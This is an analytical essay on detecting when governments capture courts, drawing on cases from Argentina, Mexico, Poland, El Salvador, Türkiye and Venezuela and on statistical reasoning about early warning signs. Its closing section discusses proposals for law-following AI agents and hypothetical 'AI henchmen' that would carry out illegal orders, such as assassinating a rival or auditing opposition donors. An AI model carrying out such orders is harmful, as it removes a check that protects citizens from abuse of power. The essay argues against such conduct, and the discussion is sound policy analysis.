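The share of cases a government loses can mislead an observer about a court's independence. Argentina's military replaced the entire Supreme Court after its 1976 coup, yet its appointees voted against it more than a third of the time while it was making its opponents disappear. Votes on the military's decrees are more revealing. About 17% of these votes went against the government from 1977 to 1981, and about 49% did in 1982 and 1983. In habeas corpus cases, which concerned people the military had detained, the share of votes against the government rose from none of 11 in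 1981 to 69% of 39 in 1982.

These samples are smaller than they look. The court had five justices, so 39 votes come from about eight cases, and votes by justices who sign the same opinion aren't independent evidence. The result for the military period is still strong. Four justices served both before and during the military's decline, and their votes against the military in decree cases rose by 41 percentage points, so new appointments can't explain the change. The result also holds when Helmke allows for 19 types of case.

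The evidence on Alfonsín is weaker. When Helmke controls for the types of case in the same way, the effect of his last two years is small and no longer statistically significant. It becomes significant again, at about six percentage points, when she groups the types that the justices were most likely to decide against him into one category. Votes against his decrees had already reached 58% in 1986, well before his final years, and were higher only in 1989.

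If Helmke is right, a rise in government defeats can be evidence that the court lacks independence and that its judges expect a change of government. In her later book, Helmke asks whether a judge who rules against the government truly disagrees with it or has some other reason, so the date of a defeat matters. In its study of 2007 to 2015, *Overruling the Executive* describes how Argentina's Supreme Court nullified President Cristina Kirchner's attempts to undermine freedom of expression. Such a ruling is better evidence of independence if it comes soon after a president's re-election than in her last months in office.

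### Following judges through a change

Mexico's Supreme Court offers a cleaner comparison because its members stayed the same. A 1994 reform gave the court new powers to review laws, and President Ernesto Zedillo in effect chose all 11 justices because his party, the PRI, controlled the Senate. Ríos-Figueroa studied their rulings in *Fragmentation of Power and the Emergence of an Effective Judiciary in Mexico* (2007) and argues that judges can rule against those in power more safely when power is divided, because a divided government finds it harder to retaliate.

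An earlier Spanish version, *El surgimiento de un poder judicial efectivo en México*, contains the estimates, which come from 261 constitutional cases that involved the PRI:

| Period | Who held power | Probability of a ruling against the PRI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| To July 1997 | The PRI held the presidency and both chambers of Congress | 7% | 2–16% |
| July 1997 to July 2000 | The PRI had lost its majority in the lower chamber | 44% | 30–59% |
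| From July 2000 | The PRI had also lost the presidential election | 52% | 36–67% |

An observer in 1996 who saw a hand-picked court rule for the ruling party 93% of the time could reasonably have called it captured. Four years later, the same justices were ruling against that party about half the time. Either they had been cautious rather than loyal, or the cases had changed. The study controls for each case's political importance but can't fully separate these explanations, because it compares three successive periods in a single country. A change in who brought cases, or the justices' growing experience with their new powers, could explain part of the rise in rulings against the party.

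Individual Mexican rulings can also be read in different ways. In 1998 the court unanimously struck down an election law that would have kept the PRI in control of the state of Quintana Roo. Finkel (2019), in *La reforma judicial como póliza de seguros*, treats this as evidence that the court was willing to confront the ruling party. But the ruling applied to only one state, and similar clauses remained in force in nearly half of the others. In a case against Zedillo about bank records that might have revealed illegal campaign money, the court waited until August 2000, a month after his party had lost the presidency, to rule against him. The ruling was unanimous, and he obeyed. Ríos-Figueroa sees the timing as strategic. Finkel acknowledges that a departing president may have been too weak to resist, but she points out that the court also ruled unanimously against Vicente Fox in September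 2001, less than a year into his term. That dispute was about daylight saving time, so the stakes were lower.

According to European Pravda's *How political infighting paralysed Poland's constitutional court* (2026), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal kept striking down Law and Justice's laws until the end of 2016, when Julia Przyłębska, whom many people saw as loyal to the party, became the Tribunal's president. The three judges in the disputed seats then began to receive cases. The government's win rate would therefore have changed little for a year after the party made its first appointments in December 2015.

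*Judicial transformation* (Dalla Pellegrina, Kantorowicz and colleagues, 2025) uses Tribunal decisions from 2003 to 2023 to test whether existing judges changed their behaviour or new judges behaved differently. It compares the votes of judges from different generations before and after the October 2015 election. Judges already on the bench showed no strong shift. The new appointees sided with the government much more consistently, so most of the change came from the change in membership.

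Comparing judges who sit together helps with the selection problem. Suppose 40 cases come before panels that include both old and new judges. The new judges vote for the government in 38 of them and the old judges in 24. Both groups heard the same cases, so the strength of the cases can't explain the gap. An observer can make this comparison after a year or two of rulings if the court publishes individual votes. It stops working when the last old judges leave, which in Poland takes at most nine years, and it is less reliable if someone steers cases to chosen judges.

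Some party alignment in judges' votes is normal. Kantorowicz and Garoupa (2015), in *An empirical analysis of constitutional review voting in the Polish Constitutional Tribunal*, found some in votes from 2003 to 2014, when few people doubted the Tribunal's independence. Alignment is a more useful warning sign when it has become much stronger than it was under earlier governments.

The laws can also change. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues cite research on Portugal that attributes the constitutional court's unusual rulings in the early 2010s to austerity legislation, with no sign that the judges had changed their behaviour. Another study they cite found indications that Austrian governments with populist parties produced more unconstitutional policies between 1980 and 2021. If a government starts passing more laws that violate the constitution, an independent court should rule against it more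 often. A steady government win rate during such a period could be a sign that the court has become more lenient.

### Ordinary cases and political ones

A court can be honest in nearly all of its work and still obey the government in the cases the government cares about. Ernst Fraenkel, a German lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, described Nazi Germany in a 1941 book as a "dual state". In one part, the "normative state", courts still applied statutes and enforced contracts, which businesses needed. In the other, the "prerogative state", officials did what they wanted without legal limits. From 1936, a Prussian law barred administrative courts from reviewing the orders of the Gestapo, the secret police. The regime could move any matter into the prerogative state by declaring it political, so even ordinary cases were safe only as long as the regime took no interest in them.

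A court's overall record can hide bias in political cases. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases against the state each year, 950 about taxes and pensions and 50 about matters important to the government. An independent court sides with the state in 60% of each kind. A captured court does the same in the ordinary cases but sides with the state in 49 of the 50 political ones. The state's overall win rate is then 61.9%, and a difference of two points could easily be chance. In the political cases alone, a court that sided with the state 60% of the time would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in at least 49 of 50 cases.

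The same problem arises in international comparisons. Bodnaruk scores judicial independence separately for social, economic and political cases in 191 countries from 1980 to 2013, and warns that a single score can make researchers miss real effects. A judiciary with 0.8 in economic cases and 0.2 in political ones would average 0.5, the same as one with 0.5 in both, although its rulings would be much more independent for investors than for opposition politicians.

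An observer has to look at the parties as well as the subject matter to identify political cases, because a tax dispute becomes political if the taxpayer owns an opposition newspaper. The chamber can matter too. Kustra-Rogatka describes a "double face" of Poland's Supreme Court, where new chambers sit beside the old ones, so a single figure for the whole court would not accurately describe either group.

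*Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (Assumpçao and Trecenti, 2020) uses 5,224 small claims cases from the state of São Paulo, Brazil, that involved people who had run for mayor or city council. Assumpçao and Trecenti expected judges to favour politicians in the hope of benefits such as larger budgets. Instead, they report that politicians won 60.8% of the time, compared with 64.5% in simulations that distributed rulings at random, and they interpret the gap as a warning from judges to politicians.

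The gap is weak evidence of punishment. The simulations redrew the outcomes of politicians' own cases, so they can't show whether other litigants do better. Politicians won 64.5% of the actual cases, so the lower figure probably comes from averaging over judges, which gives a judge with two cases the same weight as one with fifty.

Assumpçao and Trecenti's comparison of politicians with other litigants is more useful. For each politician's case, they looked up the cases numbered just before and after it and kept those decided by the same judges. Politicians who were defendants won 21.6% of the time and other defendants 24.9%, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. The difference among claimants was even smaller. They also compared candidates who had barely won a mayoral election with those who had barely lost, and found no significant effect of holding office.

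An observer of any court with numbered cases could use the same design to compare a ministry's lawsuits with those next to them in the register. Assumpçao and Trecenti plausibly suggest that any bias in small claims would be larger where more is at stake, but finding no bias in small claims reveals little about important cases. They cite a study of Brazilian corruption trials, where defendants who had won their election were much more likely to win in court than those who had lost.

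### Dissent, delay and obedience

The frequency of dissent is a poor guide to whether a court has been captured. In Hungary, dissent has increased since 2013, when the Constitutional Court became politically homogeneous and favourable to the ruling party, according to research that Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues cite. In Mexico, by contrast, 83% of the rulings against the PRI were unanimous, and the share reached 91% after the party lost the presidency.

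Who dissents together, and why, is more informative. Before 2010, Hungary's left-wing judges dissented almost only with one another. Afterwards some of the older right-wing judges joined them, which suggests that the main division was no longer between left and right. In Poland after 2015, judges increasingly used dissents to allege that the Tribunal was breaking its own procedures. These allegations appear on the day of the judgment and come from insiders, although judges who have lost a political fight also have a motive to make them.

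Delay is visible before there is any ruling to analyse, but the usual statistics miss it because they cover only finished cases. Suppose a court has ten sensitive cases, decides four in six months each, and leaves six pending for three years. The average for decided cases is six months, which looks efficient, but the typical sensitive case has waited three years. An observer should list every sensitive case when it is filed and compare its age with that of ordinary cases from the same month. Long delays usually help a government whose policy stays in force in the meantime, but if the government needs a ruling before an election, unusual speed is the suspicious sign. Delay can also come from caution, as it may have in Zedillo's case.

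The percentage of adverse rulings that a government obeys is easy to misread, because it can rise after a court is captured. Suppose a court rules against the government 20 times in one year and the government obeys 5 of the rulings. After a takeover, the court rules against it once, on a minor matter, and the government obeys, so compliance rises from 25% to 100%. The number of adverse rulings should appear next to the percentage, and a year with almost none should count as missing data.

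### Software that reads judgments

Sorting thousands of judgments by subject, winner and importance used to take teams of researchers years. Software can now do much of this work, so it is possible to follow a court month by month. But a person should check every defeat the software reports in an important case, because a single error can change the result greatly. In the example of 20 straight wins, misreading one win as a loss would cut the likelihood ratio from 840 to 40.

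A more ambitious method trains a program on past judgments to predict outcomes. In 2016 a team led by the computer scientist Nikolaos Aletras used the text of judgments to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 584 cases, and was right 79% of the time. The description of the facts was the most useful part of the text. In 2020 Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling reached about 75% with a similar approach, but only 58% to 68% when they used earlier cases to predict later ones.

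Assumpçao and Trecenti trained four algorithms on 80% of their small claims cases and tested them on the rest. The best was right 77% of the time, but the score they report for improvement over chance implies that random guesses with the same mix of predictions would have been right about 71% of the time. The amount of money at stake and the judge's years in office helped the prediction most. This doesn't establish that either one influences judges, since more experienced judges may sit in different kinds of courts or hear different kinds of cases.

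An observer looking for capture could train a program on a court's rulings from before a suspected takeover and use it to predict how the old court would have decided the new cases. Suppose it predicts that the government would win 30 of 50 important cases, and the government wins 45. If the predictions are sound, that is far more than chance would produce. But the drop in accuracy on later cases suggests that predictions quickly become less accurate even when nobody has captured the court, because the law and the disputes change.

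Programs trained on judgments have a deeper problem. Judges usually write the description of the facts after they know the result, and a captured court can describe the facts so that the government's victory looks inevitable. The program would then predict that victory, and the gap between prediction and outcome would shrink when it should grow. Using documents the court didn't write, such as the parties' submissions or the judgment under appeal, would reduce the problem, but many courts publish little besides their own judgments.

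## Combining the signs, and how early they appear

Laws, ratings, case lists and rulings can all provide evidence about a court's independence, but they become available at different times. One way to find out how long each takes is to study courts that changed hands and date when each sign appeared. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber and Mexico's Supreme Court make a useful comparison because the government replaced the people in charge over thirteen months in Poland, in one night in El Salvador and over nineteen months in Mexico.

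### Poland: thirteen months

Law and Justice won Poland's parliamentary election on 25 October 2015. On 19 November the new parliament amended the law on the Constitutional Tribunal so that it could refill five seats its predecessor had already filled. It elected five judges on 2 December, and the president swore in four of them overnight. The next day the Tribunal held that the previous parliament had validly filled three of the five seats. The European Court of Human Rights confirmed only in May 2021 that the new appointments to those three seats were unlawful, as Notes from Poland's *Poland's ongoing rule of law crisis explained* (2025) recounts.

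The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, adopted an opinion on 11 March 2016, just under four months after the first amendment. It warned that the new quorum and voting rules would make the Tribunal ineffective and endanger the rule of law. The American organisation Freedom House reacted almost as fast, and its *Nations in Transit 2016* (2016) moved Poland's rating for judicial independence from 2.50 to 2.75, on a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst. A quarter of a point is the smallest step on that scale, and the rating for independent media worsened by the same amount. The written explanation was much better evidence than the rating, because it identified the changes to the Tribunal and the abuses in electing its judges.

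The Tribunal had not yet been captured. It kept striking down the government's laws throughout 2016, while the government kept changing the rules on how it worked (Arak and Bobiński, for Freedom House, count seven amendments that year). Control passed on 21 December 2016, when Julia Przyłębska became the Tribunal's president and the judges in the disputed seats could start hearing cases. On 16 March 2017 the Tribunal upheld a law that gave regularly repeated demonstrations priority over others. In June it held, at the justice minister's request, that the rules for choosing the judges on the National Council of the Judiciary were unconstitutional, which gave the government an argument for taking over the council in December.

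V-Dem published its 2016 data in spring 2017. Because it averages scores over the year, a loss of independence dated to 21 December would have lowered the 2016 score by only 3% of its full size. The first data to cover a full year under Przyłębska appeared in spring 2018, 29 months after the first amendment and about 16 months after she took over. Davies reached a similar conclusion at about the same time without an index, writing in *Hostile Takeover* that the ruling party had direct control over the Tribunal as of May 2018. According to Jonski's *Mind the Gap*, V-Dem's 2021 report named Poland as the country that had moved furthest towards autocracy between 2010 and 2020, with a fall of 0.34 on the liberal democracy index.

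The item on high court independence did fall, but published accounts of how far are hard to find. Andreeva (2021), in *Poland*, a short post for V-Dem, calls the decrease in judicial independence since 2015 substantial and shows it in a graph without stating values. She also describes V-Dem's court packing item as showing more and more politically motivated appointments since 2014, an odd starting year, since Law and Justice took office only in November 2015. That item covers only new judgeships, so the takeover of the Tribunal shouldn't have affected it. The new chambers of the Supreme Court could explain a fall from 2018 onwards, but not an earlier one, so some experts probably answered a broader question than the one V-Dem asked. That makes the item more useful as a warning and less useful as a record of what happened.

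### El Salvador: one night

President Nayib Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly on 28 February 2021, enough to reach the two-thirds majority the constitution requires to remove Supreme Court judges. The new assembly first met on 1 May, and that night it voted to dismiss all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that reviews laws. It installed replacements within hours. The outgoing judges declared their removal unconstitutional, but this had no effect. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights condemned the dismissals on 3 May.

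On 3 September 2021, El Salvador's new Constitutional Chamber held that a president could run for immediate re-election, which the constitution had been understood to forbid. Bukele won a second term in 2024. The ruling came four months after the takeover, when almost everyone already knew who controlled the Chamber.

V-Dem first published data covering the takeover in March 2022, ten months after it happened. If its experts dated the change to 1 May, the 2021 score reflects about two thirds of it, because 245 days of the year remained. The 2022 score, published in March 2023, was the first to cover a full year after the takeover.

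To get a warning before 1 May, an observer had to look at what the government could do and how it had behaved. In April 2020 Bukele had said publicly that he would not follow a ruling by the Chamber against detaining people for breaking the pandemic lockdown. Like Poland's unpublished judgments, that defiance was a sign that the court was still resisting. Ten months later he had the votes to replace it. Both facts were public about two months before the dismissals, and neither would have appeared in a list of legal changes.

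### Mexico: a takeover with a timetable

On 5 February 2024, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador sent Congress a constitutional reform under which voters would elect Mexico's judges. It cut the Supreme Court from 11 justices to nine and put every seat on the ballot at once. His party, Morena, and its allies won a large majority in June. The Senate passed the reform on 11 September, and it became law four days later. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights expressed concern on 12 September, seven months after the bill was introduced and a day after the decisive Senate vote.

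Two more warning signs followed within weeks. At the end of October, eight of the 11 justices announced that they would leave instead of standing for election, and another constitutional amendment barred courts from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. On 5 November, seven justices voted to strike down parts of the judicial reform, one short of the eight votes needed.

The election took place on 1 June 2025, with a turnout of about 13%. Leaflets listing recommended candidates had circulated widely, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats were on them. Three of the nine were sitting justices whom López Obrador had nominated. The new court began work on 1 September 2025, almost 19 months after the bill and on a date that was publicly known a year earlier.

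It's harder to find a ruling that shows the effect. In November 2025 the new court rejected tax appeals by companies belonging to Ricardo Salinas Pliego, a billionaire and prominent critic of the government. The ruling is weak evidence either way. It could have been political punishment, but the companies had already lost in lower courts, and an independent court might well have rejected the same appeals.

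Nord and colleagues classify Mexico as an electoral autocracy since 2024, though close enough to the boundary that it could still be a democracy, and say the reform politicised the courts. They measure a fall of 0.207 on the liberal democracy index since 2019, but that index covers much more than courts, and most of the period came before the reform. If V-Dem's experts dated the change in the high court to 1 September, the court's 2025 score reflects only a third of the effect. They may have marked the court down earlier, when most of its members were waiting to leave.

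### The delays side by side

| Event | Poland | El Salvador | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal step | 19 November 2015 | 1 May 2021 | 5 February 2024 |
| Warning by an international body | 4 months | 2 days | 7 months |
| New leadership or judges in charge | 13 months | same day | 19 months |
| First ruling that showed the effect | 16 months | 4 months | unclear; disputed tax ruling after 21 months |
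| First V-Dem data that include the change | 18 months (3% of the year) | 10 months (67%) | 25 months (33%) |
| First V-Dem data for a full year afterwards | 29 months | 22 months | 37 months, if V-Dem publishes in March 2027 as usual |

The V-Dem percentages rest on the assumption that the experts date the loss of independence to the day the new people took charge. In all three countries, someone who read the bill or the list of votes in parliament had warning at least ten months before V-Dem's scores showed the loss. International bodies responded quickly to changes already made and more slowly to threats that were still proposals.

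All three cases ended with the government's people in charge, so they can't show how often the same early signs appear without a capture. Israel showed signs like Poland's, with a hostile majority, a law on the court's powers and a stream of foreign warnings. Its government announced a plan to limit the Supreme Court in January 2023, and on 24 July parliament barred courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court annulled the law by eight votes to seven. Nord and colleagues date Israel's loss of liberal democracy status to 2023. An observer who took that change of category as a sign that the court had been captured would have been wrong, but would have seemed right if one judge in the majority had voted the other way.

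### Türkiye and Venezuela against a constructed control

Researchers can measure the size of a takeover much better once they have data from the years after it. They usually use the synthetic control method, which compares the country with a weighted mix of similar countries, as Aydin-Cakir did for Hungary and Poland.

Garoupa and Spruk (2024), in *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence*, applied it to Türkiye. A referendum in September 2010 enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 members to 17 and changed the council that appoints, transfers and disciplines judges. The government said this would bring the country in line with European practice. In late 2013, after prosecutors charged businesspeople and ruling-party politicians with corruption, the government removed or reassigned hundreds of judges and prosecutors. After the failed coup of 2016, it purged more than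 a quarter of the country's judges and prosecutors.

Garoupa and Spruk built their comparison from 15 Mediterranean countries without armed conflict. For high court independence, the mix that best matched Türkiye before the referendum was 60% Cyprus, 28% Portugal and 12% North Macedonia. The two scores were close in 2009, at 1.84 for Türkiye and 1.73 for the mix. V-Dem converts its experts' answers to a scale centred near zero, so these aren't points out of 4. By the end of the period Türkiye's score was 1.20 lower than the mix, or 0.9 standard deviations. The gaps were larger for purges, at 2.87, and court packing, at 2.18.

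To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, they pretended that each of the other countries had held the referendum and calculated its gap the same way. From the first years on, at most about 10% of countries had a gap as large as Türkiye's for packing, purges and constraints on the executive. For high court independence, the gap wasn't statistically significant in the first few years. An analyst who had run the same test in 2012 would have found clear evidence of packing but no firm evidence that the court had become less independent.

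This may be how a takeover normally looks in expert ratings, since experts see appointments at once but need a run of rulings before they change their minds about the judges. It could also be a limit of the method. With only 16 countries, any one of them has a 1 in 16 chance, about 6%, of ranking first in a random ordering, so one year's gap can never be overwhelming evidence.

Garoupa and Spruk also tested whether 2010 was the right date. They moved the supposed start back to 2002, when the ruling party first won an election, and found no divergence until after the referendum. They then moved it forward to 2017, when another referendum expanded the president's powers, and found that the scores had already separated. They date the reform to 2010 in some tests and 2011 in others, so the timing is accurate to about a year. These checks need data from before and after each candidate date. The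 scores came from a V-Dem release more than ten years after the 2010 referendum, so they reflect whatever the experts had learned by then.

Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) did the same for Venezuela in *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization*, with data from 1960 to 2021. In 1999, Hugo Chávez's first year as president, an emergency commission gained the power to evaluate judges, officially to modernise a corrupt and slow system. High court independence fell on average by more than 2.6 relative to the synthetic control. A simpler comparison with the average of the other countries gives a fall of about 3.6, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

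Scholars had disagreed for years about when Venezuela's courts lost their independence. Some chose a 2000 law that gave Chávez special powers, others chose the 2004 law that packed the Supreme Court, and one chose 2015–2017, when the court stopped pretending to be independent. Garoupa and colleagues conclude that the damage began in 1999, a quarter of a century before their study, and that the later laws entrenched it.

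The study's figures from before 1999 show how hard it would have been to recognize the capture of Venezuela's high court at the time. The court's independence score fell from 1.24 in 1993 to 0.65 in 1994, and to 0.45 in 1998, before Chávez took office. An observer who raised the alarm when the score fell by half a point would have done so five years too early, under a different government. Choosing the comparison countries also requires judging which courts have been captured. Venezuela is compared with countries where the government had never completed a takeover of the courts, including El Salvador and Mexico. El Salvador met that condition until the last eight months of the data. One year hardly changes the result, but anyone repeating the study with newer data would have to leave El Salvador out.

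### Faster sources

Event trackers can shorten the delay. International IDEA's Democracy Tracker, for example, publishes short monthly reports on events in more than 170 countries, with an assessment of how much each one matters, so a reader learns of a bill or a dismissal within weeks. But a tracker entry isn't a separate sign, and counting both a law and the entry about it would count one fact twice.

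Surveys can also run more often than once a year. The Bright Line Watch project asks several hundred political scientists every few months to rate democracy in the United States from 0 to 100. It also asks about principles such as whether the elected branches respect judicial independence and whether the judiciary can limit the executive. The average democracy rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. V-Dem also recorded a large fall for 2025, but published it 13 months later, in March 2026.

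Bright Line Watch and V-Dem agree on the direction, and with some 500 respondents, sampling error in the Bright Line Watch average is unlikely to exceed a point or two. But both rely heavily on American academics, who read the same newspapers and may share the same mood. February 2025 was also only a few weeks into the new presidency, so the experts were probably rating what they expected as well as what had happened. A quick survey is best treated as an early version of the V-Dem score, not as an independent check on it.

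Automated news monitoring covers more countries. Machine Learning for Peace, based at the University of Pennsylvania, uses software to count 20 types of event each month in online news from 65 developing countries. PDRI-DevLab, the research group behind it, argues that yearly updates such as V-Dem's can be too slow to capture rapid change. According to Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space*, the collection holds more than 120 million articles from nearly 350 domestic outlets and 30 international and regional ones. The domestic outlets matter because international media focus on high-profile events. The monthly counts are published quarterly (OECD), so an event in January may not appear before April.

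The software's accuracy depends on how people classify the articles used to train it. In the version that Machine Learning for Peace describes in a slide presentation, the team trained a language model on 9,875 articles, each classified by two people. That is an average of roughly 500 articles for each of 20 types of event, with fewer for rare types. The types cover civic life generally, from protests and legal challenges to pressure on the media, and none of them is the capture of a court. If the numbers rose, an observer would have to search the underlying articles to find out whether judges were involved.

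Even good software would struggle to detect events that get little news coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country produces 10,000 articles a month and a model looks for dismissals of judges. It recognises 80% of the relevant articles and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. In an ordinary month it flags about 50 articles, all of them mistakes. In a month with 20 relevant articles it flags about 66. Chance alone would produce a count that high in one or two ordinary months out of 100, or about a dozen false alarms a year across 65 countries. If the dismissals produced 200 articles, the count would jump to about 209, but people would notice an event with that much coverage without the software.

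Press coverage may also stop. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues list as becoming more autocratic, 32 increased media censorship, the most common tactic. If a government censors the news before it moves against the courts, the monthly count will be too low when it is most needed. Official gazettes and court websites are less affected, because new laws and appointments usually have to appear there to take effect.

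### How often courts are captured

An observer needs a base rate to turn a sign into a probability, and nobody seems to have published one for court capture. V-Dem's data give a rough substitute. A study that Nord and colleagues summarise counted 105 episodes of autocratization (a substantial decline in democracy) over the past 25 years. V-Dem's latest report covers 179 countries, so the rate is about 2.3% per country per year (105 / (179 × 25)).

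The figure is only a proxy, and it could be wrong in either direction. V-Dem identifies these episodes with its electoral democracy index, which covers matters such as elections and free expression but has no judicial component, so a government that captured a court and changed nothing else wouldn't appear. Some of the episodes happened without a capture, and others began in countries whose courts were already obedient. Of the 44 current episodes, 28 began in democracies. If the same share held for all 105, about 67 did. There were roughly 90 democracies in most of those years, so a democracy had about a 3% chance per year of starting an episode. If between half and all of those episodes involved capture of the highest court, the base rate of capture would be 1.5% to 3% per year, and 2% is a reasonable rough estimate.

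The base rate has also changed over time. Nord and colleagues count 12 countries in decline in 2005 and 44 in 2025. The 2% figure is yearly, so the risk builds up. If an observer last checked a court five years ago, the chance that it has been captured since is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%, before considering any new evidence.

V-Dem's counts for the latest years are the least reliable part of the calculation, because V-Dem records an episode only once small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on the index, and then dates it back to the year the decline began. Today's count will probably rise as V-Dem adds episodes that have already begun. Ten episodes appeared for the first time in the 2026 report. The decline began in 2024 in the United States and Kuwait, 2017 in Togo, 2016 in Cambodia and 2013 in Croatia. Across all ten, the median gap between the first year of decline and 2025 was two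 and a half years. Four of the ten had been on the previous year's watchlist, which gave an extra year's warning.

### Multiplying the evidence

With a base rate of 2% a year, governments would capture 20 of 1,000 independent courts in one year. A sign that appears in 80% of captures and 5% of other cases would appear in 16 of those 20 courts and 49 of the other 980. Of the 65 courts with the sign, 16, or about 25%, would be captured.

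The sign is useful, since it raises the probability of capture twelvefold. But three out of four alarms are false, because the sign wrongly flags 5% of uncaptured courts, and these far outnumber captured ones.

Now add a second sign of the same strength, independent of the first. Independent here means that, among captured courts, the second sign is no more common where the first has appeared, and that the same holds among the rest. It appears for 12.8 of the 16 captured courts and 2.45 of the 49 others, so the probability rises to 12.8/15.25, or 84%. With odds, each sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and the calculation is a multiplication:

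| Evidence | Odds of capture | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| One sign | 2 × 16 = 32 to 98 | 25% |
| Two independent signs | 32 × 16 = 512 to 98 | 84% |
| Two signs, the second mostly repeating the first | 32 × 2 = 64 to 98 | 40% |
| First sign present, second absent though it has had time to appear | 32 × 0.21 = 6.7 to 98 | 6% |

The row for a repeated sign uses a likelihood ratio of 2. This would be right if, once the first sign had appeared, the second followed in 90% of captures and 45% of false alarms. The Venice Commission's opinion on a new court law is probably a repeated sign, because the law usually prompts the opinion and the Commission also criticises laws in countries where the court survives. Mistaking a repeated sign for an independent one is a serious error, since it turns an estimate of 40% into one of 84%.

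An observer who waits for both signs misses about 7 of the 20 captured courts. Acting on either sign catches 19 of the 20 but raises about 96 false alarms, so only 17% of the alarms are correct. Which rule is better depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm.

The last row of the table is easy to misuse. A missing sign is evidence of independence only if it would have appeared by now. Two months after a dismissal, V-Dem hasn't published a new score, so the lack of a fall isn't evidence either way and the probability stays at 25%. A government that took over a court in January and pointed to its unchanged international ratings in December would be relying on this mistake.

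Base rates can also lead to double counting. If a country's government has already begun to restrict the press and the opposition, an observer might reasonably start at 10% instead of 2%. One sign would then raise the probability to 64%, and two independent signs would raise it to 97%. But the observer can't also count the country's falling democracy score as a sign, because that score was the reason for starting at 10%.

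### Which signs are independent

In spring 2016 an observer of Poland had a new law on the Tribunal, an opinion from the Venice Commission and a worse rating from Freedom House, and V-Dem's data came later. These were closer to one sign than four, because all the experts were reacting to the same amendments and appointments. On the illustrative numbers, the law brings the probability of capture to 25%, and the other three signs together bring it to perhaps 40%.

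That 40% was also the chance that the government would gain control of the Tribunal, not the chance that it already had. The Tribunal had just struck down the government's own law on its procedures, which a captured court would have been very unlikely to do. Officials who stopped obeying it in March 2016 because they expected its capture would have helped to bring that capture about. In Poland and Mexico, an observer needed to keep updating two estimates, one of whether the court was already captured and one of whether it would be within a year, but in El Salvador the capture happened too quickly for the two to differ.

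Better candidates for a second sign are who sits on the panels, how the court assigns sensitive cases, and how new and old judges vote in the same case, because these depend on what happens inside the court after the law has passed. An innocent reform that alarmed foreign experts would leave most of these unchanged. They still overlap partly with the first sign, since a new appointment rule can change voting patterns without anybody giving orders, but the overlap is much smaller.

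It takes many rulings to tell whether a court has been captured. In the earlier example, an independent court sided with the government in 70% of important cases and a captured one in 98%, so a single government win has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. The March 2017 ruling on demonstrations would have moved the estimate for Poland from 40% to 48%. Ten wins in a row have a ratio of about 29 and would have moved it to 95%. At one such case a month, the tenth win would have come in late 2017, only a few months before V-Dem's data for that year. The systematic study of how new and old judges voted, by Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues, came out in November 2025, ten years after the first appointments.

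The composition of the panels was visible much sooner. The Tribunal had held in December 2015 that three of the new judges' seats weren't vacant, and its previous president had kept those judges off cases for a year. From early 2017 their names appeared on its judgments. An observer could interpret this without a sample, by checking the names at the top of a new judgment against the 2015 ruling.

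## Whether an AI system could tell at the moment of decision

A lawyer who doubts a court's independence can read its next few judgments before deciding, but an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as filing documents or moving money, may have to act on a ruling within seconds. Some legal scholars want such agents to refuse to do anything illegal, which would require the agents to determine whose reading of the law to follow.

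*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design agents to serve their users loyally but refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which avoid breaking the law only when breaking it would hurt the user. The paper is most concerned about henchmen in government, because fear of prison or disgrace may lead a human official to refuse an illegal order but would not deter software. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) borrows an example from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a military unit to assassinate a political rival. Soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, but a unit of AI agents that were loyal but not law-following might carry out the order.

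*Law-Following AI* (2025) doesn't require an agent to obey every law perfectly, and it allows the agent to take legal risks sometimes. The core parts of constitutional and criminal law matter most, and those are also the laws whose interpretation a government seeking more power has most reason to control.

### How a captured court undermines the proposal

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as a constraint on AI partly because AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group, whereas laws come from legislatures and people mostly agree on where to find them. O'Keefe and colleagues write that law also has "established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes" about its meaning, and that ethics has nothing similar. They count interpretation by an independent judiciary among the checks that protect people's rights under the law.

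A captured court still follows its usual process but is no longer independent. Capture can happen quickly, and in El Salvador the government gained control of the highest court in one night. Suppose a president orders AI agents at the tax office to audit every donor to the opposition, and the agents refuse because the constitution forbids it. The president's lawyers ask the constitutional court, which the president's party controls, and within a week it rules that the audits are lawful. An agent that treats the court's rulings as final now has to carry out the audits it refused to do. Law-following AI therefore protects people from a government only while that government doesn't control the highest court.

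In Poland the legal process produces incompatible answers because the government disputes the standing of the Constitutional Tribunal and of the Supreme Court judges who sided with the Tribunal. An AI agent in a Polish ministry couldn't follow the law by following the courts until somebody had settled which judges were legitimate.

Automatic obedience would also make courts more worth capturing. A government with a favourable ruling normally still needs thousands of officials to act on it, and some of them will delay. Identical AI agents would all comply at once. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that a single district judge might change the law for every agent in the country, and that pressure on judges will grow as agents do more. They propose that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Such a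 panel would be hard to influence, but a government that controlled the court above it could have its rulings overturned there.

Kolt (2026) raises a related problem in *Superintelligence and Law*, arguing that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on more legal roles.

### Predicting what a court would do

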